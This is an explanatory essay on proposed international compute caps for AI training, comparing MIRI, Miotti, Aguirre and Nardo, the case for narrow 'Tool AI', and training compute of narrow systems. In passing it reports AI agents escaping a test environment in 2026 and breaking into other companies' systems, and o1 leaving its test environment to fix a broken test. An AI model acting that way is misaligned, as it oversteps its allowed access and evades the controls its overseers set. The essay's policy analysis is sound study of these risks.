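| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | Forbidden | On the line | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Largest runs by late 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

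"Forbidden" here means that nobody could train such a model under the rule. MIRI's exemption for existing models would leave little room to improve them, since its post-training limit would allow only 0.02% more compute for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The leading companies do not publish compute figures for their newest models, so any estimate for December 2026 has to come from the trend. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a rate of 4.8-fold a year for frontier models since 2020. At either rate, the largest training run would have passed 10^27 FLOP by about the middle of 2026 and would now be somewhat above 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

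That extrapolation could be too high. About a third of the growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely, so growth should slow unless companies build bigger clusters even faster. Still, the largest training runs are probably now close to Aguirre's limit or above it.

### Miotti's cap and the tier below it

Miotti set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, which *Taking control* describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT, and supported the number with several observations. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected from the growth of computing power that machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had already scored at the 90th percentile on a bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

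The first three observations are reasons to act soon, but they would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 equally well. Only the last is relevant to where the limit is set, because it means that a cap at this level would affect few developers. By Nardo's figure, GPT-4 had used 28 times the proposed limit.

The lower tier could prove stricter than it looks. Developers working between the two limits would have to give a regulator positive evidence that their system keeps the risk of extinction acceptably low. Miotti suggests they might show that they understand how the system reaches its conclusions, that they can stop it from ever producing certain content, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. The requirement is modelled on nuclear regulation, in which an operator must show that a plant keeps the added risk of cancer for its neighbours below a set figure.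 But Miotti also writes that AI experts do not yet know how to show safety in this sense. If regulators insist on evidence that nobody can supply, they will in effect ban systems above the lower limit.

Miotti's draft treaty sets that point at 10^21 FLOP. A run of that size takes 280 to 560 hours on one H100 and costs roughly $600 to $1,100, by the conversions given earlier. The treaty's wording is milder than the paper's because it requires safeguards rather than evidence of safety. Even so, a student project could need an outside audit that costs more than the training.

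### Aguirre's higher limit

Aguirre wants the cap only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and leaves lesser dangers to other laws. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool", because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Aguirre thinks only a quite low limit could prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he does not propose one. Instead, he would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality, and would later require licences for those systems.

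The cap of 10^27 FLOP was higher than the training compute of any system when Aguirre published the essay in 2025. It would therefore not have forced anyone to withdraw an existing product, and he thought only a few large companies would have to do anything to comply. He expected better evidence to justify a larger or smaller figure. Under the essay's appendixes, an international agency could lower the cap to offset better methods, or raise it if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety. Developers could also avoid strict liability by keeping their models to at most a tenth of the caps, or 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running.

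A limit of 10^27 FLOP does not guarantee that a system trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would be safe. The argument for this limit is that states might agree to it quickly, which was most plausible when it restricted nobody. If the largest training runs have now passed 10^27, adopting the limit would mean stopping work in progress. Raising it above those runs would mean setting the limit according to what the industry has already done.

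### MIRI's argument for a low limit

MIRI would rather limit capabilities than compute, but developers find out what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model might already be impossible to contain. MIRI therefore settles for limiting compute, which is known before training starts. It accepts that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value and one set too high would be very dangerous, and says that nobody knows where "too high" begins.

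Scaling laws are not enough to determine where the limit should be. They predict a model's loss, but a regulator would also need to know what loss corresponds to, say, the ability to carry out AI research unaided. Researchers have linked compute to scores on some benchmarks, but benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to real work. The laws also assume fixed methods and data quality, and both are improving. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement, so the limit could have a better basis later than when it first took effect.

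When MIRI set out its reasoning, frontier AI seemed close to some of the abilities that MIRI fears. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced that it planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. The comparison is fair if the losses from stopping are small compared with those from going over the cliff. Critics who expect great benefits from AI, or who doubt the danger, would dispute that.

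MIRI also allows for a delay of one to two years between the agreement's proposal and its taking effect. It quotes an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would then match the capability of a run that used 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing.

Larger clusters are easier to notice, which is a reason for a higher limit, but MIRI gave this reason little weight. It set the monitoring threshold, 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A run of that size would take 16 H100s one to two weeks and cost about $6,000 to $11,000.

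MIRI openly describes the result as a gamble, and it involves two bets. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. The agreement also restricts research into better methods, and monitors would check that approved runs use only the old ones. The second bet is that illegal discoveries will not be enough to build superintelligence below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody monitors training.

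MIRI's stated aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew how much better they could get before becoming too dangerous. Because it doesn't know, it recommends staying below the frontier. Its aim is narrower than that of someone chiefly concerned about job losses, who might want a limit so low that no new model ever surpassed the existing ones.

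### The objection from larger runs

Developers have gone far above 10^24 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and one reader of MIRI's proposal argued that its limits were therefore too strict. The largest runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the 16 H100s that the agreement would leave unmonitored in any one facility would need almost 2,000 years to match one. The reader thought the rules could safely tolerate about 64 chips, which would need some 50 years to reach the frontier even if methods became ten times more efficient.

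MIRI's staff replied that with 8-bit numbers the chips would be twice as fast as the reader assumed. They thought the rest of the disagreement came mostly from the starting point, because the reader measured the danger from 5 × 10^26 FLOP and MIRI from 10^24. In its written case, MIRI already grants that the frontier models of the time were not dangerous in the relevant sense, and it does not treat 10^24 as a level known to cause disaster. The gap between the cap and the frontier is a safety margin, which better methods would shrink.

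Past runs can't show that future runs of the same size would be safe, because future runs would use better methods. This argument is less convincing within MIRI's own plan, which would also restrict the research that produces those methods. If the restriction held, the harmless record of the largest runs would be direct evidence about the methods that were still legal. Those methods had not produced superintelligence with 500 times the compute the cap allows, and a cap of 10^25 would still be fifty times below the largest runs.

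The low cap is therefore mainly a safeguard in case research continues despite the ban. If methods improve threefold each year, they would use up a 500-fold margin in a little under six years and a fiftyfold margin in about three and a half. Setting the cap at 10^24 rather than 10^25 thus adds roughly two years if the ban fails completely, and less if progress is faster, as MIRI suspects. The drawback is that new models can use only a tenth of the training compute the higher cap would allow.

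The record has also become less reassuring since that exchange. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in 2026 did nothing close to catastrophic, but they broke into other companies' systems.

A critic from the opposite direction considered the possibility that 10^20 FLOP, about a day of computing on a single H100, would be enough for superintelligence. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the critic concluded that planners should ignore the possibility and choose limits they can enforce. MIRI's cap also poses a political difficulty because it is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's figure. Legislators would have to ban models that are currently too small for the special duties their own laws place on the most powerful ones.

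### Limits that rise on a schedule

Nardo's proposal is named after the order of magnitude, or OOM, which is a factor of ten. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year is 58% a year, a doubling every 18 months or a hundredfold increase each decade. The starting point is 10^24 FLOP in 2022:

limit in a given year = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP

The limit reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and 10^27 in 2037. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but would have had to wait until March 2029 under this limit. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would become legal around mid-2035.

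Nardo modelled the idea on the Paris climate agreement's 2 °C target, as a number that people with different motives and policies could agree on, and proposed no means of enforcement. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo defends the limit on economic grounds, estimating that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little extra benefit. The base year is 2022 because, if the schedule started on the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying them.

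The schedule is also meant to account for better methods. It limits what Nardo calls the effective training footprint, which includes the compute of any earlier model that a developer builds on. If an invention halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, the compute of models that use it counts double. This would stop developers from getting ahead of the schedule through better methods alone, but people would have to agree on how much compute each invention saves. One commenter suggested tracking a basket of benchmarks, much as economists track prices to measure inflation. Nardo liked the idea and proposed limiting compute directly and using the basket to adjust the limit. The commenter later noted that developers might respond by moving into fields that the basket did not cover.

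Other readers discussed how a limit that rose more slowly than chips improved would leave a growing stock of unused computing power for anyone willing to break the rule. Nardo's limit doubles every 18 months, a little faster than the traditional two-year doubling of transistors per chip, so the gap between the limit and the available hardware should slowly close.

A more basic difficulty with Nardo's plan is that the limit rises every year whether or not anybody has learned to control the systems it permits, and each increase is more dangerous without that progress. One reader preferred a moratorium that would last until researchers had made measurable progress in understanding AI. Under MIRI's plan, or Miotti's, the limit rises only when somebody decides to raise it, so it stays where it is if there is no progress. But companies can plan around a fixed schedule like Nardo's, and may accept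 it more readily than a ban with no end date.

Another complaint was that the limit was unfair, because companies that had not yet trained a model like GPT-4 would have to stay behind OpenAI until 2029. Nardo answered that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The critic replied that those powers could back the treaty with force, and that owning GPT-4 gave OpenAI nothing comparable.

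### How many models a fixed number catches

A fixed limit affects more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. One extrapolation of recent trends estimates how many released models will exceed two common figures by the end of 2028:

| Training compute | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

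The forecasters were thinking of reporting thresholds. They worried that a government that underestimated the count would hire too few staff to enforce its rules, or would burden more companies than it had intended. Under a cap, the same numbers would represent models that nobody was allowed to train. A cap of 10^25 FLOP adopted early enough would rule out most of those 165, and a cap of 10^24 would rule out more. The forecast therefore gives a rough idea of how the number of models ruled out by a fixed cap would grow over the years.

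The same work considers thresholds defined relative to the largest training run at the time, which would slow the growth in the number of regulated models. This makes sense for a reporting rule, because officials mostly want information about the leaders. It does not suit a cap, because a limit set at a tenth of the largest run would stay the same as long as everyone obeyed it and rise whenever somebody broke it.

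### Whether one international body may exceed the cap

Miotti would let one organisation, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), train above the limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI. The consortium would bring researchers from all member states to a closed site with an isolated network and security clearances. Since nobody else could legally compete, it could work without the hurry that makes companies careless. It would study how to control very capable systems, and would build them once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely.

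Miotti's draft treaty is stricter than this. It contains no exemption for a consortium, and bans human-level AI at any amount of compute.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project to build superintelligence while the main risks remain. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If the danger is that people lose control of the system, it hardly matters who owns it. An international laboratory would end the race but still wouldn't know how to align the system. Aguirre's plan has no exemption for a joint project either, though he says he would also support *A Narrow Path*, which sends all frontier development through a single international body. He thinks it would need even more political will than his own proposal.

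As a compromise, Bilge's treaty gives the joint laboratory its own ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of what the largest training runs used in 2025. Under that limit, the laboratory would not be allowed to reproduce models that companies already sell, even though it is meant to work ahead of industry.

Miotti's version also has a conflict of interest, because MAGIC would set the limit that binds everyone except itself. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. MIRI would give the power to an even narrower group, a council initially made up of the United States and China, although neither member could train above the cap.

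The strongest argument for an exemption is that the cap ends only when somebody can show how to build more capable systems safely, which requires research. MIRI's plan lets researchers keep using existing models, some trained with hundreds of times the capped amount of compute, and allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Those may be enough if the problems of controlling superintelligence already appear in weaker systems. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a mistake. That is a good reason to keep everyone below those levels, but it also means that experiments on weaker models may never provide the evidence needed to lift the cap.

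## The argument for narrow AI and the rules that exempt it

Wherever the limit is set, a cap would stop people from training some useful models. Advocates think this loss would be small because they believe the gravest dangers come from one kind of AI system, and people can get most of what they want from other kinds. Aguirre has developed this argument in the most detail, and the rules that would exempt narrow systems are largely based on it.

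### The triple intersection

In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system that combined all three at or above the level of top human experts would lie in what he calls the triple intersection. He expects the worst outcomes from such systems because the same combination makes humans so effective. These systems could replace people wholesale instead of helping them, and Aguirre thinks people could not control them.

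Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute most large-scale risks, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and new biological weapons, to AI that becomes more capable but remains a tool, and they think humanity could probably survive these risks. They worry more about systems that stop being passive tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently.

A system that lacks one of the properties is easier to control, and one that lacks two is easier still. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives three examples of the least problematic AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but can only play Go. A small language model will discuss any subject, but not very well, and only when prompted. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can only bid. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre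 thinks managing them would take major effort.

Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that stays outside the intersection and under human control. It includes narrow systems, general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general systems of human rather than superhuman ability. A tool can still be dangerous. He contrasts a chainsaw, which is safe enough in careful hands, with a pet tiger.

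For Aguirre, control means that people make the important decisions and that developers guarantee limits on what a system will do wherever it acts alone. The guarantee must give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers already do in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre wrote in 2025, researchers could prove such things only for fairly short programs, but he expected AI to extend the method. Read strictly, this standard would exclude most AI agents now on sale, because developers have no accepted way to calculate the probability of failure for a large neural network.

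### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little by staying outside the intersection. Many systems that recognise images, make scientific predictions or play games already outperform humans at their one task while using far less compute than his cap allows. The world has plenty of physicists and biologists, and he would rather give them better tools than build artificial ones. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real drawback.

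He also cites Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind. Webb thought that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody ever trained a larger model. But GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and Webb assumed that developers would keep refining models like it. His estimate therefore supports the claim that people would lose little under a freeze on model size that kept today's general models, but it is little evidence for that claim if they had to rely on narrow systems alone.

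Aguirre expects a mixture of general and narrow training. A developer with a fixed compute budget might use half of it for general pre-training and half for training on a limited range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general ability. Under his cap of 10^27 FLOP, each half could be as large as the biggest training runs of 2025.

If a great benefit turns out to require a system inside the intersection, people could still build one later, once they knew how to do it safely, but they could not undo a catastrophe. This reasoning assumes that everyone capable of building such a system also waits, and it is less persuasive to people who are ill now.

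### AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler made an earlier case for bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. Companies were already selling AI as separate services, such as translation, image recognition and search. Drexler argued that the range of services could grow to cover nearly every task at a superhuman level, without any one system doing everything. General intelligence would then be a property of the whole collection, which would include services for developing new ones.

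Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another, and stops. Knowing a lot of history, chemistry and psychology would help it translate better, and it might come to know more than any human. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate the text it is given, because computation spent on other aims would be wasted. Drexler concludes that a system can know about many subjects without acting outside its task. He also separates development from use. A finished translator does not need to retrain itself, so its developers can test a stable product before releasing it.

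Drexler's model supports Tool AI but not a compute cap. He expected specialised services to automate AI research too, and thought the basic technology could then improve itself very quickly with little human guidance. He considered this safe as long as people carefully managed the applications. MIRI's restrictions on research and SB 27, the bill California lawmakers introduced in December 2026, are both meant to slow that process. Drexler also warned that advanced services could make it easier to build dangerous agents, which is a reason to want a cap even if one favours his design.

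AI companies train one large general model and adapt it to each service, rather than training a separate model for each, because a single expensive pre-training run can then support many products. Narrow systems may therefore need help from the law. Aguirre thinks a cap would provide some, because systems made of separate, understandable parts take more engineering than one enormous network, and limiting the network's size would make that extra work worthwhile.

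### Rules that favour narrow systems

The simplest rule is a compute cap with no specific exemption for narrow systems. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow most of them because, as Miotti argued, they do not depend on scaling. Officials would not have to decide which systems are narrow. However, a cancer detector that needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train would be as illegal as a chatbot that needed the same amount, unless Miotti's international consortium trained it.

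Aguirre's liability rules depend on what a system can do. Normally, a person harmed by a product like software has to show that somebody was at fault. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to explosives and wild animals, the developer pays even if it took every care. Aguirre would impose this on anyone who creates or operates AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. The liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible would be liable and would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

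Developers could return to ordinary liability through what lawyers call a safe harbour. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human list five grounds for claiming one:

- The system is small, with training and running compute at least ten times below the caps.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below human experts at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that its developers specifically designed and trained it for.
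- It is passive, meaning that even after modest modification it can do little without direct human involvement.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

A developer who claims that a system is small only has to supply credible compute estimates. For the other grounds for exemption, an agency or accredited auditor must approve a safety case, which is a reasoned argument backed by evidence. A self-driving car could qualify because it is narrow, and a modest personal assistant because it is weak. Aguirre hopes that the threat of strict liability would lead companies to avoid the triple intersection until they can build such systems safely. Legislators could also introduce strict liability quickly, without waiting for detailed technical standards.

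Liability works mainly through fear of a later lawsuit, which is little comfort if the harm is a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that it is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and would add regulation in five risk tiers:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
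| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus a kill switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

MIRI's draft agreement starts from a ban and makes exceptions. The international agency that runs the agreement could grant carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exempted project could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Its runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, each of which would otherwise need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, could be presumed approved. But either country could veto a carve-out, so a medical company might lose its exemption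 over a dispute unrelated to AI.

The draft treats research the same way. It restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose systems but encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as that work does not advance general cognitive abilities.

People could also keep using existing models, however large. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so a ban on using them would have been unenforceable. In August 2025, they also saw no obvious sign that running existing models would substantially advance progress toward superintelligence. They add that governments will have to control inference too if someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. The signatories of the 2026 open letter on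 pacing think AI may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, the exemption for existing models is much riskier than it was when MIRI wrote it.

### AlphaFold and GPT-4 under the rules

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Aguirre counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which AlphaFold does. It isn't general, and it isn't autonomous because it only returns a prediction. Because it has only one strong property, it belongs in RT-1, and its training doesn't need approval. Whether it needs a safety case before release depends on its risk and use.

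GPT-4 is strong in generality, because it performs tasks that its developers never specifically trained it for. Aguirre lists it as an example of a system strong in neither autonomy nor intelligence. It therefore falls in the same tier as AlphaFold, which also has one strong property. The tiers count strong properties regardless of which ones they are, so they do not favour narrow AI as such.

A plain compute cap separates the two much more sharply. According to Keep the Future Human, AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4.

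| Rule | AlphaFold | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tiers | RT-1 | RT-1 |
| Aguirre's safe harbours | Narrow and passive | Weak and passive |
| Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Allowed, without monitoring | Existing copies allowed; a new run of that size forbidden |

More recent chatbots fall into higher tiers. Aguirre rates o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as strong in intelligence, and it is also general, so it belongs at least in RT-2. Autonomy can push a model higher, and the test for it covers any system that somebody could easily adapt to carry out long tasks alone. Companies now sell their leading models as agents that do this. Those models would need approval before training under RT-3, and would be illegal under RT-4 if they exceeded either compute limit.

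Counting properties puts some systems in tiers that look odd. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, counts as both general and intelligent, so it would need registration and audits that GPT-4 would not. A self-driving car that drove as well as a human expert would also move up to RT-2, although it would qualify for a safe harbour from strict liability because it is narrow. Aguirre accepts in Keep the Future Human that the count can also place a system too low, and says an expert virology system probably belongs in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

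### Small general models and large narrow ones

A compute cap limits a model's size, but a small model can still be general. GPT-3 could write essays, translate and answer questions, and it was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below MIRI's limit. A driving model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would need an exemption from that limit. Aguirre's higher cap would allow far more capable general models, but it would also block any narrow system trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, because RT-4 applies to "any model" above the cap.

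Advocates can reply that the cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, and that a small general model is harmless because, on their account, danger requires high capability as well as generality. This is a fair answer as long as small models stay weak, which depends on how capable better methods can make them. Advocates expect few large narrow systems, and MIRI's exemptions exist for those few.

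The carve-outs are hard to apply when a narrow task requires broad knowledge. *Keep the Future Human* notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough. A driving company might therefore have good reasons to train a very large model on all kinds of video and text, and could end up with a model that others could adapt to many uses. MIRI's inspectors could notice this because they would see the code and the data, but they would still have to decide how much general knowledge a car may have.

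### From tools to agents

The idea of Tool AI is older than Aguirre's version. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent, by contrast, would calculate the best action and then carry it out.

The best-known objection comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Its first argument is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, better software can at most double the speed of decisions. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human. Human involvement can even make the results worse. Gwern writes that in a form of chess where people and computers play as teams, the human at first chose most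 of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents are better at thinking. A system that can choose its actions can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and when to look something up. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well as any tool, and better wherever acting helps. This reasoning shows that agents have an advantage, but not how large it is. Many buyers might accept a slightly worse tool for safety, but few would accept a much worse one.

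Training may also produce agents even if nobody chooses to build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, says that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its main example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Gwern thought a similar worry was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, proved good at playing the part of an agent.

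Drexler thinks the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI is weaker than it looks. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions in financial markets and on battlefields, where speed matters. Strategic decisions carry higher stakes and allow more time, and leaders can judge an AI system's advice before they act on it. This argument works well for a cabinet or a company board, but much less well for ordinary work such as programming or answering customers, where mistakes do little harm and an employer saves money by removing people from the process.

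Aguirre largely concedes the technical point. He writes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers could deliberately train systems to plan poorly, or train oracles that avoid questions about what to do. But others could probably undo these measures if developers published the weights, so he wants strong restrictions on what companies may release.

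His main reply is that strict liability would create pressure against adopting agents, opposing the pressure to adopt them that Gwern insists will remain even if regulation slows or stops their adoption. A company that added autonomy to a general, expert system would also have to pay for any harm the system did. This might work for companies that have assets to lose and operate under the law, but it would do less to deter criminals or hostile states. Gwern's argument does not refute Tool AI as a policy, but it shows that the policy would need constant enforcement, because the market will not settle on Tool AI on its own.

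Another objection is that tools could make future agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that plan and forecast would accelerate future agents, which could use those abilities immediately. If people are going to build agents anyway, it may be better to speed up work on agents and hold back planning tools, so that the first agents appear while the tools are still weak. This is nearly the opposite of Aguirre's advice, and it is right only if restrictions on agents are bound to fail, which Aguirre's whole programme is designed to prevent.

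### General systems from narrow parts

Somebody could also connect many narrow systems to make a general one. This is Drexler's goal, since he expects broadly capable systems to work by coordinating narrower ones. Aguirre also likes composite systems in which no single part comes close to AGI, provided people can follow what passes between the parts and control the whole. But if a company replaced the human coordinator with a program, the composite could have all three properties even though every part was narrow.

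Aguirre's compute rules account for this, because his causal count adds up the training compute of every model that contributes to an output, and his speed limit treats connected networks as a single system. Suppose a company links 20 specialised models, each trained separately with 10^26 FLOP. An answer that drew on all of them would count as 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the training limit. But an answer that drew on five would count as 5 × 10^26 FLOP and be legal, so a program that picked a few specialists for each question could cover every subject without exceeding that limit.

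In a long task, by contrast, each step builds on the outputs of earlier steps, and the count restarts only where a human significantly changes the input. An agent that worked alone for days, consulting one specialist after another, would add each new model to its total and eventually exceed the cap, but the same system would stay legal if a person stepped in regularly. The rule therefore restricts autonomy more than breadth, which suits Aguirre's purpose well, provided someone can keep the necessary records.

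MIRI's limit applies to each training run separately, so a company could train 20 models of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and connect them without exceeding it. MIRI's restrictions on research might prevent this. Scher and colleagues say the research ban would have to cover better methods for running models as well as training them. But their definition of frontier methods excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a model's weights, and a company can connect models using little more than these techniques.

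### Defining "narrow" in law

Every rule that favours narrow AI by name must define it. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines it as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, and lists Siri, Alexa and AlphaFold as examples. Siri and Alexa set alarms, play music, answer questions and control lights. If those tasks form one family, a lawyer could probably argue that most products are narrow AI. Aguirre himself says his categories are points on a continuous spectrum.

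A legislature can avoid the problem by defining general AI and exempting everything else, as California does with the three conditions in SB 53. Drexler's translator is hard to classify under this approach. Its developer trained it on text about everything, and others could probably adapt it to many tasks, but it produces only translations, so it seems to fail the condition that a model be designed for general output. The result depends on what the developer designed the system to do, which the developer can easily describe in whichever way is more convenient.

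It would be safer to judge a system by what it could do after someone modified it. Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems includes such a test, but his definition of a narrow system does not. The translator could therefore count as narrow when released, even if a few days of further training would turn it into a chatbot. If the definition did cover modification, some useful systems with broad knowledge would lose their exemption.

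MIRI's test for research can also be hard to apply, because it is often unclear beforehand what will advance general abilities. A laboratory looking for new drugs might invent a training method that also improves chatbots. Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to the agency's research division, which could answer researchers' questions and move the boundary as circumstances changed. They compare this with the American officials who decide which facts about nuclear weapons are secret. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

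Aguirre puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a system qualifies for a safe harbour under standards that companies, non-profits and government agencies would work out together. Vague wording would then mostly hurt developers near the boundary, who could still fall back on the compute test. In Keep the Future Human, he distinguishes between AI that the law should prohibit, which must be defined as precisely as possible, and AI that it should manage, where grey areas are tolerable. He therefore defines the prohibition by a number of FLOP and uses words like "narrow" only to set a developer's duties and liability. Under MIRI's carve-outs, the same kind of judgement would determine whether a company may train its model at all.

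## What narrow systems achieve and what training them takes

The claim that narrow AI would fill much of the gap left by a cap is strongest for the best-known narrow systems. According to published figures, training them took far less than 10^24 FLOP, the lowest cap in the leading proposals, and several clearly beat earlier methods. The claim is weaker for the largest biology models, which exceed that cap, and weakest for mathematics, where the major successes of 2026 seem to have come from general-purpose models.

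### Training compute of well-known systems

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. Those for Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by its developers Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. The paper gives total training compute only for the full version, so the smaller version's figure is an estimate based on its reported size and the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

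| System | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Under 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | 1.1 × 10^20 | Yes |
| AlphaStar (2019) | The video game StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Shapes of proteins | 3.0 × 10^21 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Shapes of proteins joined to other molecules | 4.1 × 10^22 | Yes |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather forecasts | 2.1 × 10^22 | Yes |
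| GenCast (2024) | Weather forecasts with probabilities | 8.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| FGN (2025) | Weather forecasts with probabilities | 9.6 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | Reading and writing DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | Yes |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designing proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Evo 2, full version (2025) | Reading and writing DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | No |

ESM3 is so close to the limit that whether it would be legal depends on how its training compute is counted. It has 98 billion weights, and Brixi and colleagues list 771 billion training tokens for it. By the usual formula, one pass through those tokens would take 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale, the developer, reports a total above 10^24 FLOP in its announcement, *ESM3*, so the training run probably went through the tokens more than twice.

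The figure of 1.1 × 10^20 operations for AlphaZero is almost certainly too low to cover all of its training. DeepMind used 5,064 chips, which could perform that many operations in about four minutes, but the chess version trained for nine hours. Most of the chips played practice games to produce training data, and the figure seems to leave out that work. Even so, all 5,064 chips running at full speed for nine hours would have performed only about 1.5 × 10^22 operations.

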